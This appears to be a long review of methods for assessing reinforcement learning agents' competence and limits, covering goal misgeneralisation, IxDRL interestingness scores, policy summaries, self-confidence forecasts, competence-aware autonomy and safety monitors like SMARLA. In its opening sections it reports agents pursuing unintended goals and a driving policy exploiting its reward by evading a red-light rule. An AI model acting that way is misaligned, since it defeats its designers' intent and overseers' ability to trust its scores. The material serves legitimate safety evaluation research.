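KataGo blundered while pursuing what was, in effect, the right goal. An agent can also keep all its skill in a new situation but use it to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls this goal misgeneralisation and distinguishes it from a capability failure, in which the agent stops doing anything sensible.

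In their main experiment, an agent learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the right-hand end. The reward was correct, since only the coin earned points, but going right had always led to the coin in training, and the agent had learned to go right rather than to reach the coin. By contrast, the Tartu driving policy that steered around the end of the red-light line was collecting exactly the reward its designers had written.

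A driving agent could pick up a wrong goal in the same way. If the car in front stops at red lights in every training episode, the agent may learn to copy that car. Its average score would be excellent until it followed a car through a red light. This example is hypothetical, as the experiments so far come from games and mazes.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent can have a near-perfect average and still have learned the wrong goal. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and α now stands for the share of training situations in which the right and wrong goals call for different behaviour. An agent with the wrong goal loses at most 1 in each of those situations and does as well as possible everywhere else, so its average is at most α below the best achievable. If α is 0.5%, that gap is at most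 0.005. Training never reaches the exact optimum, so it stops once the average is within some margin ε of the best achievable. If α is no larger than ε, an agent with the wrong goal can therefore pass as fully trained. The proof shows that such an agent is possible, but does not establish how likely training is to produce one.

Experiments suggest that a few revealing examples can be enough, but the number needed varies. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In the maze tasks of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, standard training needed about 1% of levels to be revealing in one task and about 10% in two others. They also tried training that looks for situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return and practises those more often. This removes the problem in theory and usually helped in practice, but it failed when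 revealing situations were extremely rare. In the most complex task, one version did worse than standard training because it misjudged the best possible return. The approach also needs a reward that is correct in those rare situations and a simulator that can produce them.

Making an agent more skilled does not necessarily make it safer. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of how the world works and a model of what is rewarded. If the reward model is biased, improving the world model can make matters worse, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

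It would help if assessors could predict which goal an agent will adopt. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a given shape and colour in a maze, then gave each agent new choices between pairs of objects. A simple ranking of the objects for each agent predicted about 90% of its unseen preferences. Agents trained on one goal and then another kept part of the first preference, so retraining may not erase a goal learned early.

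Brown and Young's agents mostly relied on shape rather than colour. In an earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line relied on colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. An assessor therefore can't assume that different agents will rely on the same feature. Brown and Young have a method that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history with good accuracy, but only for their small mazes.

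Sometimes an assessor can find the mistake by reading the policy itself. In a case study in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), the policy is a decision tree, a set of if-then rules short enough for a person to follow. The goal was always in the top right corner during training, and the rules showed that the agent had solved that one layout without learning to look for the goal. Most driving policies are large neural networks, which nobody can read this way.

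### When an average is enough

There is a good argument for using the average. If the weights $w_c$ match the driving a fleet will really do, and each failure counts in proportion to the harm it causes, then the average multiplied by the number of episodes is the total expected harm. People hurt in ordinary conditions matter as much as people hurt in rare ones. By this measure, B is slightly better than A, with 1,000 failures per million episodes against 1,099. If hand-directed junctions made up less than about 0.9% of episodes instead of 1%, A would be the better choice, and rejecting it in favour of B because of its 10% failure rate at those junctions would lead to more failures in total.

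This is enough for some decisions. An insurer setting a premium for a whole fleet needs the total. So does an operator choosing between two finished systems for the same routes, or a government deciding whether a fleet would cause more or less harm than the drivers it replaces. All of them still need good estimates for the rare conditions, which can contribute most of the total, as they do for A.

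A score that combines frequency and severity can also hide rare, severe failures. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied 15 language models carrying out digital tasks and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Their safety score uses the classical definition of risk, the probability of a violation times its expected severity. They give a severe violation a weight of 1 and a mild one 0.25, so an agent with severe violations in 1% of tasks scores the same as one with mild violations in 4%. They leave this score out of their overall reliability average and treat any decline in it as crossing a separate, hard limit, reasoning that averaging would obscure rare catastrophes.

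The overall failure rate is not enough to decide where a car may drive. If the fleet moves to a district where the rare kind makes up 5% of episodes, A's failure rate rises to about 0.51% while B's stays at 0.1%. If the operator can instead keep A away from hand-directed junctions, its rate falls to 0.01%, a tenth of B's. Deploying A with that restriction might then be the best decision, provided the car or its dispatcher can recognise such a junction in time. Nobody could reach that decision from the overall rates of 0.11% and 0.10% alone. Developers also need the breakdown by kind of episode to choose what to train next.

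Who is harmed also matters. About nine in ten of A's failures happen at the hand-directed junctions, and a regulator may reasonably refuse to expose the people there to that risk even if the total risk is acceptable.

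## What does inspecting a trained agent reveal about its abilities and limits?

Sorting test results by operating condition reveals a weakness only if somebody has thought of the right condition. Inspecting the agent's internals can suggest where to look. Besides an action, a trained agent's networks produce a probability for each possible action at every step and, in many designs, an estimate of the future return. If that estimate drops sharply during a drive, that moment is worth examining, even if the drive ended well and nobody had labelled the situation.

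Sequeira and Gervasio built a toolkit called IxDRL to find such moments. They call the method interestingness analysis because it picks out what a person would probably want to investigate. *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio, 2022) describes an earlier version with five measures, tested on one video game. Sequeira and Gervasio tested IxDRL, which has seven measures, on three tasks.

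### How interestingness analysis works

The analysis starts from a finished policy and has five steps.

1. Run the policy many times from varied starting conditions.
2. At each timestep, record the observation, the action, the reward and the numbers that the agent's networks produce.
3. Convert these records into a score between −1 and 1 on each of up to seven dimensions.
4. Average each run's scores, and group together the runs with similar averages.
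5. Train a second model to predict the scores from features a person can name, and work out which features affect its predictions most.

| Dimension | What it describes | How IxDRL computes it |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The return the agent predicts from here on | The value function, rescaled so that the lowest value in all the runs is −1 and the highest is 1 |
| Confidence | How strongly the policy favours some actions over others | The evenness of the action probabilities |
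| Goal conduciveness | Whether the predicted return is rising or falling | The slope of the rescaled value over the last few timesteps |
| Incongruity | How far the result of a step differs from the prediction | The reward plus the new prediction, minus the old prediction |
| Riskiness | How much depends on choosing the right action | The gap between the predicted returns of the best and worst actions, or a substitute based on action probabilities |
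| Stochasticity | How much the results of the same action in the same state vary | The spread of the returns the agent predicts for each action |
| Familiarity | How well the agent's experience covers the situation | The agreement between several models that predict the next state |

For an agent with *n* possible actions, with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$, confidence is

$$C = 1 - 2J, \qquad J = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log p_i$$

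*J* is an evenness index that ecologists use to measure diversity. It is 0 when one action has all the probability and 1 when all actions are equally likely. Suppose a car can brake, hold its speed, steer left or steer right, with probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. Then *J* is about 0.12 and confidence is about 0.76. With four equal probabilities, *J* is 1 and confidence is −1. If the car could pass an obstacle equally well on either side, and the policy gave each side a probability of 0.5, confidence would be 0. Low confidence can therefore mean either that the agent has several good options or that it has none.

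Incongruity is the temporal-difference error, which many reinforcement learning algorithms also use to correct their predictions during training:

$$I_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})$$

IxDRL then divides it by the range of rewards observed in the task. Suppose again that a pedestrian steps out on 1% of the occasions when the car passes a parked van at speed. An agent that has learned the correct values predicts a return of about 13.2 as it approaches. When a pedestrian steps out, the prediction falls to −100 and the incongruity is −1 + 0.9 × (−100) − 13.2 = −104.2. The rewards run from −100 to 20, so dividing by 120 gives about −0.87. On a pass where nobody appears, the score is about 0.01. The score clearly marks the bad moment, but only when the collision is a second away. Over many passes the positive and negative scores cancel out, so their average is near zero and can't be used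 to detect the danger.

For familiarity, the agent needs an ensemble of *K* models, each trained separately on different samples of its experience. Each model predicts the next state, and

$$F_t = 1 - \frac{2}{K^2}\sum_{i,j} d\left(\hat{s}^{\,i}_{t+1}, \hat{s}^{\,j}_{t+1}\right)$$

where *d* is the distance between two predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1. If all the models agree, familiarity is 1. If four of five models agree exactly and the fifth differs as much as the scale allows, then 8 of the 25 pairings have a distance of 1 and familiarity is 0.36. Disagreement is a sign of epistemic uncertainty, since models that have had plenty of relevant data should give similar predictions. But models trained in one simulator can also agree on the same simulator error.

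Some algorithms don't estimate a return for every action, so IxDRL calculates their riskiness from the gap between the two highest action probabilities instead. This makes the name misleading, because a car whose two most likely actions have probabilities of 0.97 and 0.01 would get a riskiness of 0.92 even if it were holding its speed on an empty road. Sequeira and Gervasio acknowledge that this version of riskiness is usually close to the confidence measure.

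### Tests on three games

Sequeira and Gervasio trained one agent for each of three tasks, stopping short of the best possible performance so there would be limitations to find. They then recorded 1,000 runs of each agent.

In the Atari game Breakout, the agent moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a brick wall. Its mean score was 110, with a standard deviation of 143, and it often got stuck bouncing the ball in an endless loop after clearing most of the bricks. In Hopper, the agent controls a simulated one-legged robot that must hop forward. It averaged 3,415, with a standard deviation of only 105, which the researchers rate as very good. The third agent commanded troops in a battle in the strategy game StarCraft II. It destroyed the enemy's main building in 36% of runs, lost all its units in 25% and ran out of time in the rest.

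Confidence is not a measure of competence. Hopper performed best of the three relative to its task, yet its mean confidence was about −0.8, while the StarCraft agent won barely a third of its battles and had a mean confidence of about 0. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because joint movements are continuous and IxDRL has to use a different formula for them, but the recordings show why such a good agent can score so low. An agent has no reason to prefer one action when they all lead to much the same result. Hopper's confidence in moving the robot's foot rose to about 0.3 as it prepared to jump and was lowest in mid-air, when moving the foot makes little difference.

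For Breakout, each run ended when the agent lost a life. The researchers grouped the runs by their interestingness scores alone, without using the game score.

| Group | Runs | Mean score | Mean length (timesteps) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 451 | 12 | 248 | Early in the game, with little progress |
| 1 | 226 | 318 | 2,879 | Early in the game, with good progress |
| 2 | 70 | 359 | 740 | Broke through at the sides and cleared the wall from above |
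| 3 | 190 | 29 | 332 | Late in the game, with a few bricks the agent could not finish off |
| 4 | 63 | 37 | 166 | Lost the ball after it bounced off the right-hand side near the bottom |

The groups explain the average score of 110, which is typical of none of them. The agent averaged about 19 in 704 of the runs and about 328 in the other 296. A developer could use this to decide what the agent should practise, starting with the last bricks, which are hard to clear.

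The table also shows that all 70 runs in group 2 had the same score and length, as did all 63 in group 4. The agent was replaying two episodes, so these 133 runs are much weaker evidence than 133 different situations would be. The grouping also depended on a human choice. The standard criterion favoured 14 groups, but the researchers chose five because they were easier to illustrate.

For the feature analysis, the researchers described each moment of the StarCraft agent's play by 529 features, such as the distance to the enemy's main building and the health of each side's troops. They trained a second model on about 1.3 million timesteps to predict the interestingness scores from these features. They then applied SHAP, a method that calculates how much each feature raised or lowered a prediction. Distance to the enemy, the health of both forces and whether the agent was attacking the main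 building had the most effect on value.

The same method can examine a single moment. In one run, the agent's confidence in directing its aircraft dropped suddenly. The replay showed that the aircraft had turned away from the main building while the agent's ground troops were fighting nearby, and the SHAP values pointed to the same events. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest retraining the agent to keep its ground troops out of such fights when it has aircraft.

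This kind of explanation has gaps. SHAP explains the second model, which may reach the same score as the agent for different reasons. The second model also predicted incongruity and goal conduciveness poorly, so the researchers left both out, although these are the dimensions that respond to sudden changes. The analysis can attribute a drop in confidence only to features that someone has listed.

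### Why the scores do not measure competence

IxDRL's value score has no fixed zero because each agent's predicted returns are rescaled to range from −1 to 1. An agent with predicted returns from −50 to −40 would therefore have the same range of scores as one with predicted returns from 10 to 20. The score can show which moments are better or worse for one agent, but not whether that agent is good enough, or even better than another.

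The available dimensions also depend on how the developer trained the agent. Of the three test agents, only Hopper had the ensemble needed to measure familiarity, and the StarCraft agent lacked stochasticity as well. Two companies that trained their driving policies by different methods might not be able to give a regulator the same set of scores.

A more basic problem is that every dimension uses the agent's own estimates or its reward, so any errors in those carry over into the analysis. An agent can have high confidence, high value and low incongruity while reliably doing the wrong thing. KataGo's estimates were badly wrong in the games it lost to the adversary. The Tartu policy that dodged red lights was getting the reward it had learned to expect, so its incongruity was probably low.

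These scores are still useful for choosing what to test. A developer could collect the moments when familiarity was low or the predicted return fell sharply, build simulated scenarios around them, and measure the failure rate in those scenarios against an outside standard. However, none of the three tasks involved driving, so it is unknown how many dangerous traffic situations this search would find. The 2023 paper also did not include a user study.

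### Summaries for people who are not experts

A policy summary is a short selection of episodes meant to convey how an agent behaves in general. A fleet operator is more likely to watch a video than to read a SHAP plot, but nobody can watch thousands of hours of driving, most of which would be uneventful.

The best-known method comes from Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*. It defines the importance of a state as

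$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the return the agent predicts if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy afterwards. This is the same quantity as IxDRL's preferred form of riskiness. The program runs the agent, keeps the five most important moments it finds, and adds the timesteps just before and after each one. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV replaces a clip only with a more important one of a similar situation, so that the summary doesn't show five versions of the same scene.

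Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three agents trained on 200, 400 or 2,000 games of a version of Pac-Man. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose one to play for them, with a ten-cent bonus for picking the better one. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips misled people most when the agents differed most, possibly because the best agent took more risks early in the game. In a second experiment with 48 people, the odds of a correct choice between the two agents that were hardest to tell apart were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with HIGHLIGHTS.

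People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. For one pair of agents, participants chose more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest viewers of a short summary may not realise what it omits. They also note that a poorly trained agent may misjudge which states are important, so its summary can omit the scenes that matter most.

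Choosing the better of two agents is also easier than judging whether one is good enough, but even comparisons can be difficult. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents may behave alike in the most important states and differ greatly elsewhere, so their HIGHLIGHTS summaries could look much the same. The paper proposes summarising the situations in which the two policies disagree. HIGHLIGHTS is still a standard point of comparison, and *From Actions to Words* (2025) used it as the baseline in a user study of written summaries.

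#### The Frogger study

In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2019) asked whether people could also identify an agent's particular weaknesses. They trained three agents to play Frogger, a video game in which a frog must cross a road and then a river, jumping from log to log. The "optimized" agent played well and reached level 4.6 on average. The "high-vision" agent detected cars from too far away. It was hit less often than the others but wasted so much time that it averaged only level 2. For the "fear-water" agent, the researchers raised the penalty for dying in the river from 200 to 10,000. It never entered the river and never got past level 1.

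The researchers recruited 82 people online and analysed the answers of 77. Each person saw six of eleven types of summary, with clips of all three agents side by side. Participants believed the players were human. Most summaries had four clips of about five seconds each. Participants then judged where each player spent its time, where it needed practice, whether it could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help.

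The table compares their answers with the agents' actual results for seven of the summary types. Scores range from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the greatest possible difference). The two middle columns cover comparisons among the three agents.

| Clips shown | Ability to reach advanced levels | Need for help | Where the high-vision agent needs practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-value moments | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
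| Lowest-value moments | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| Most frequent situations | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| Rarest situations | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| Half frequent, half rare | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| One clip of every kind | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| One sequence from a low to a high value | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.32 |

No single type of summary worked for every agent and every question. Clips of frequent situations gave viewers an accurate impression of skill but a very poor one of who needed help, while clips of rare situations did the opposite. Mixing the two worked well on all three measures in the table. Showing one clip of everything seems to have confused viewers, and it left them least confident. Each type of summary had only 36 to 50 viewers, so small differences in scores mean little, but the large differences show how much the choice of clips can change people's judgment of the same agent. A company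 that chose its own clips for a regulator could therefore create a false impression without faking anything.

No type of summary worked well for the fear-water agent. On the question of where it needed practice, the best result was 0.44. This may be partly because answers were scored against the number of deaths in each region. The agent never died in the river because it never went in, so anyone who said it needed practice there would have been marked down for a sensible answer. A count of crashes at junctions would have the same flaw if a car avoided junctions.

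### Do explanations help people decide when to rely on an agent?

Someone supervising an agent should leave it alone when it is right and step in when it is about to fail. Many studies ask people for their impressions of an agent, which is easier than testing whether they can do this. *CausalXRL* (2026) asked participants whether its explanations had helped them understand the agents and whether they could anticipate the agents' next moves. In the "trust calibration" task in *ReShap* (2026), people watch pairs of clips and rate their trust in each agent on a five-point scale. To show that trust is well calibrated, researchers would have to compare these ratings with how often each agent is right.

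Tests of understanding are more informative. In two small experiments with 20 and 21 people, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) found that its summaries and explanations improved people's answers to questions about the agents' behaviour. But a person can predict what an agent will do and still not recognise that the action is a mistake.

Research on AI advice measures reliance directly, by recording whether a person accepts a recommendation and whether that decision is correct, though the systems are usually not reinforcement learning agents. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), plain-language explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16% (95% confidence interval 0% to 33%). The gain was 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in the other. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found no significant benefit from written explanations.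 *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which explanations made people rely on AI too much, because they accepted plausible text without checking it.

*Engaging with AI* did find a significant improvement when people could see how confident the AI was. Copying that design by putting IxDRL's confidence score on a dashboard would be risky, because a confidence display helps only if the system is usually right when the score is high and wrong more often when it is low. Hopper's score would have alarmed a supervisor throughout, even though the agent performed nearly flawlessly.

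An explanation can also be accurate when the agent gives it and wrong a moment later. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) tested an agent that announced its intentions aloud while working with a person. The announcements helped people adapt to the agent faster but weakened their bond with it. The agent chose a new intention at every timestep, so it did not always do what it had just announced. A car that signalled it would give way and then pulled out could be more dangerous than one that gave no signal.

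Two recent studies are closer to driving. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025) had people direct a simulated self-driving car through a city. At each junction a program recommended a turn and gave a reason, and about 30% of the recommendations were wrong. Among 30 participants, explanations in sentences led to fewer mistakes than decision trees or highlighted images. However, the program was an ordinary route planner, and the researchers wrote the explanations by hand. They put telltale signs in the wrong ones, such as a mention of the weather, and trained participants to spot them. A real driving policy's errors would not come with such signs.

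Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, tested a reinforcement learning agent on a simulated four-lane highway. They deliberately made it flawed by having a crude policy, which only accelerated or only braked, take over in the leftmost lane. Their program chose five episodes to show people, based on how well a simple model trained on those episodes could predict the agent's actions in others. The 160 participants watched either a high-scoring or a low-scoring set of episodes, then saw pairs of paused traffic scenes and chose the one in which they would take control. Those who had seen the high-scoring set chose better (p = 0.02) and were more likely to identify the left lane as the problem.

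This is direct evidence that the choice of examples affects how well people judge when to intervene. It does not show that a summary is better than none, because every participant saw one. The task was also much easier than supervising a car. Participants knew they had to intervene in one of two scenes, and the traffic stood still while they decided. A safety driver has to notice the problem while the car is moving, perhaps after hours without incident. In an earlier pilot, Menkes and colleagues also found that when a summary included a collision, people tended to remember the collision and overlook the agent's speed and lane changes.

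## Can an agent tell when a task or situation is beyond it?

A safety driver's job would be easier if the car warned of trouble in advance. Before a trip, it could forecast that the task is too hard, so that a dispatcher can cancel. It could also raise an alarm on the road when the situation has become too hard, as long as that leaves enough time for a fallback. Either warning is useful only if somebody has checked how often it is right.

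### Forecasts before a task

Israelsen and colleagues developed a forecasting method called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. It divides an agent's confidence in a task into five factors.

| Factor | Question |
|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | Are the likely results of the task good enough? |
| Solver quality | Is the method that produced the policy good enough for this task? |
| Model quality | Does the agent's model of the world match what really happens? |
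| Alignment quality | Does the agent's objective match what the user wants? |
| Past experience | How well have this agent and similar ones done on similar tasks? |

The evaluator sets a standard for each factor, and the score depends on how far the agent is likely to exceed or fall short of it. The standard is separate from the agent's expected return. A designer can multiply every reward by ten without changing how the agent behaves, so nobody can tell whether a return of 500 is good until someone decides how much is enough.

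The researchers' main example is a self-driving truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to steal them. The truck gets −100 for each time step on the road, +1,000 for reaching its destination and −1,000 if the gang catches it. Before the trip, the agent simulates it many times, using its own policy and its model of the roads and the gang. Each simulated trip gives a total reward *z*, without discounting, and the evaluator chooses the lowest acceptable total, *z\**. The score for outcome assessment, in its simplest form, is

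$$I_O = \frac{U - L}{U + L}, \qquad U = \mathbb{E}[\max(z - z^*, 0)], \qquad L = \mathbb{E}[\max(z^* - z, 0)]$$

*U* is the average amount by which trips exceed the standard, counting trips that miss it as zero. *L* is the average shortfall, counting trips that meet the standard as zero. The score runs from −1 (certain to fall short) to 1 (certain to exceed the standard). With *z\** = 0, the truck meets the standard if it arrives within ten time steps and the gang never catches it.

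Suppose that in 70 of 100 simulated trips, each totalling 600, the truck arrives after four time steps, and in the other 30, each totalling −1,200, the gang catches it after two. Then *U* is 420, *L* is 360 and the score is about 0.08. The truck usually succeeds, but each failure loses twice as much as a success gains, so its confidence is close to neutral. If the customer wants the doughnuts within five time steps, *z\** rises to 500 and, with the same truck and road, the score falls to −0.76.

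In one test, the researchers simulated 10,000 trips on a single road network with the best possible policy. The gang caught the truck on slightly more than half the trips, and the score was negative. Further training could not have helped, because the road layout made the task too hard. On other layouts, the score was higher when the truck had more escape routes.

This score can be high even when an agent has rare disasters. Suppose a car exceeds its standard by 10 points on 999 drives out of 1,000 and crashes on the other, falling short by 1,000 points. Its score is about 0.82, which sounds reassuring despite the crash rate. Israelsen and colleagues also allow separate scores for separate outcomes, and a version that only counts successes and failures. But that version gives 0.998 to a car that crashes once in 1,000 drives and 0.99998 to one that crashes once in 100,000, so a regulator would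 learn more from the crash rates themselves.

#### Solver quality and the remaining factors

For solver quality, the agent compares the rewards it can expect from its own planning method with those of a slower "trusted" method that has more computing power. The comparison uses the Hellinger distance,

$$H^2 = 1 - \int \sqrt{p(r)\,q(r)}\;dr$$

where *p* and *q* are the probability distributions of the total reward *r* under the two methods. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The score also takes account of which method has the higher average and how large the difference is compared with the usual range of rewards. It runs from 0 to 2, and 1 means that the two methods are equally good. Since the truck can't run the trusted method on every trip, the researchers trained two neural networks on 341 random road networks to predict how well that method would do.

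In direct comparisons, a planner that looked ten steps ahead scored 1.01 on a network with 13 intersections, but only 0.43 on one with 45, where the trusted planner looked 25 steps ahead. Looking further ahead did not always help. On the larger network, a planner that looked one step ahead scored 0.83, higher than planners that looked 4 to 19 steps ahead. The researchers suggest that those planners detected enough danger to delay moving, which lost them points.

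The scores have to be read together. When the researchers used a policy that had not been fully computed, every simulated trip ended with a negative total reward, and the outcome assessment score was −1. That forecast was correct, but a dispatcher who saw only that score might have blamed the road instead of the unfinished policy.

The researchers work out only outcome assessment and solver quality in detail. An agent could assess its model by comparing its predictions with logs of past trips, but it has no logs for a road network it has never driven. For alignment, the researchers know of no way to check that a mathematical description of a task includes everything the user cares about. These gaps matter in driving because an agent can be confident in a forecast that is wrong due to a wrong model or a badly chosen reward.

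Even so, forecasts can help the person who approves or cancels a trip. Israelsen and colleagues describe an online experiment in which 255 people made this decision for the doughnut truck. Participants earned money for successful deliveries and paid a heavy penalty if they approved a trip on which the gang caught the truck, or a light one if they cancelled. Those who received reports on both outcome and solver quality completed more deliveries on average than the other groups. The experiment took place in simulation, where giving an agent an accurate model of the world is much easier than in traffic.

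#### Forecasts by deep reinforcement learning agents

The truck's agent plans with a model that its designers wrote. A deep reinforcement learning agent often has no such model and must learn one before it can simulate its own trips. Israelsen and colleagues report that later studies did this for various tasks in noisy environments, using the version of the score that counts successes and failures, and that the resulting forecasts were well calibrated. When forecasts are well calibrated, tasks given a 70% chance of success succeed about 70% of the time. The surveillance drone that Conlon, Acharya and colleagues built in 2022 is part of this research.

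A learned model is likely to be least accurate where the agent has had the least practice. Self-play could add another error. If the Tartu policy predicted its own success by simulating traffic made up of copies of itself, which had their own way of avoiding one another, the prediction would probably be too optimistic for a road with human drivers.

### Checking the designer's assumptions

Another approach is to check directly whether the conditions the agent depends on are present. *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) does this in three phases.

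1. The designer lists the assumptions behind the robot's decision-making algorithms and writes a small program to check each one. Other programs estimate how much of the task the robot has completed.
2. The robot runs these checks before and during the task and converts the results into a list of numbers.
3. A model trained on earlier trials uses those numbers to correct the robot's normal forecast, and the robot compares the corrected forecast with the required standard.

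For a car, the assumptions might include visible lane markings and brakes that reach a certain deceleration. Suppose the normal forecast for parking is 40 seconds and the limit is 50. The checks show faint markings and a slippery surface, and in the most similar earlier trials the car took 15 seconds longer than the normal forecast. The corrected forecast is 55 seconds, so the car should look for another space.

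Cao and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots, one in a maze and one that moved freely, and on a real robot that arranged coloured blocks on a table. They report accurate predictions when conditions stayed the same and when the surroundings or the hardware changed partway through. None of the tests involved driving. The researchers acknowledge that the checks take effort that designers could have spent making the robot better at its task.

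Israelsen and colleagues object that a sophisticated agent may depend on a huge number of assumptions, and that checking them all could take more computation than making the decisions. The objection is especially serious for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Designers can check for a known problem such as faint lane markings, but many of the policy's assumptions are regularities in the training data that nobody wrote down, such as a pedestrian who always appears from the right. If nobody has noticed a regularity, designers can't check for it.

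### Learning when to ask for help

A car that can't forecast its own limits could learn them from a human supervisor. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that chooses both an action and a level of autonomy. From lowest to highest, the levels are handing control to a human, asking permission before acting, acting while a human watches and can override it, and acting alone. The agent uses the human's approvals, refusals and overrides to learn how the human is likely to respond in each situation. It needs the human's permission before it tries a level that its current rules forbid.

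Basich and colleagues use "competence" in an unusual sense. For an action *a* in state *s*, it is the level of autonomy *l* with the lowest expected cost:

$$\chi(s,a) = \arg\min_{l} \; q\big(s,(a,l);\lambda_H\big)$$

Here *q* is the expected total cost, including the cost of human help, and $\lambda_H$ is the true probability of each human response. The researchers stress that this describes the human and the agent together, not the agent's own abilities. If the supervisor underrates the car, the car's "competence" is low. By the same logic, a supervisor who trusts the car too much could teach it to drive alone where it shouldn't.

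In their simulated driving experiment, an obstacle blocked the car's lane on a single-lane road. The car had to edge into the oncoming lane to see whether anything was coming, and a vehicle behind could close the gap it had left. At first, the car needed permission to pull out. After fewer than 60 responses from the simulated supervisor, it chose the best level of autonomy in almost 90% of all possible situations, and it passed the obstacle without supervision. It had met the remaining situations rarely or never, so the supervisor had taught it little or nothing about them.

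*Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022), a longer study, added a simulated map of Amherst, Massachusetts. The car learned to avoid the town centre and the university, where pedestrians, blocked views and single-lane roads would often have required human help. It learned the best level of autonomy everywhere it could reach, even with inconsistent supervisors. However, a supervisor who was consistent 80% of the time had to give roughly twice as many responses as more consistent ones.

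The researchers also simulated a cautious supervisor who took over in certain weather or at night. The car recorded these conditions but did not use them in its decisions, so the interventions seemed random and it handed over control too often. The researchers then added a procedure that identified which recorded conditions explained the supervisor's behaviour and included them in later decisions. Preliminary tests on a prototype car had suggested that even designers with expert knowledge would miss such conditions.

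These results depend on supervisors who understand the car's abilities and step in before it does something it can't handle. In the 2022 simulations, the car loses 10 points for handing over control, 1 for being supervised and another 10 if the supervisor overrides it. If *p* is the probability of an override, a supervised attempt loses 1 + 10*p* points on average, which is less than 10 until *p* reaches 90%. If we ignore the rest of the trip, the car would score best by continuing to attempt a manoeuvre that its supervisor stops eight times in ten, unless the supervisor forbids it. If the supervisor missed one dangerous attempt in 100, and each miss lost the car 10,000 points, the 90% limit would fall to about 8%.

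The car in these studies also planned with a model of the road that the researchers supplied, rather than following a policy trained by reinforcement learning. It learned only about the supervisor. A developer could try the same method on a learned policy, but would need new evidence that it worked.

### Detecting unfamiliar situations

A supervisor can't give feedback on situations that have never come up. An out-of-distribution detector is meant to recognise them by comparing current sensor data with the training data. It calculates a novelty score and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The score might be the distance to the most similar training example or, as in the familiarity score, the disagreement among several models. A developer can set the threshold so that, say, 1% of familiar inputs cause a false alarm.

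Novelty and danger only partly overlap. A lorry with an unusual paint job is unfamiliar but harmless, while a parked van is familiar but dangerous if the policy passes it too fast. Suppose testers collect 1,000 unfamiliar situations, and the policy handles 950 safely and fails in 50. A detector that flags 900 of the safe situations and 20 of the dangerous ones has found 92% of the unfamiliar situations but only 40% of the dangerous ones. Reporting only the 92% would be very misleading.

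A robot's sensors may also miss some dangers. Basich and colleagues give the examples of black ice on a pavement and an obstacle in dense fog. A detector that uses the same sensors would then receive data that looks like an ordinary scene.

### Predicting violations

A monitor can instead learn to predict failure directly. Cao and colleagues cite work by Daftry and colleagues, who trained a separate model to predict a robot's chance of failing from its sensor data. They also cite Kuhn and colleagues, who used data on a vehicle's motion to predict disengagements, when an automated car hands control back to a human or the human takes it.

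Zolfagharian developed SMARLA, a monitor of this kind for reinforcement learning agents, in *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (2024), with funding that included a grant from General Motors. SMARLA uses the agent's predicted return for each action instead of camera images or other inputs, and groups situations with similar predicted returns into "abstract states". A model trained on earlier episodes then estimates the probability of a safety violation from the abstract states seen so far.

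Unlike a simple display of the agent's confidence, this design can account for an agent that is often very optimistic just before it crashes, because the second model can learn to treat that optimism as a warning. But it can learn this only from violations in its own training data, and it needs a predicted return for each action, which some policies don't produce. Zolfagharian tested SMARLA on simulated highway driving and two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill. All three are less varied than driving on city streets.

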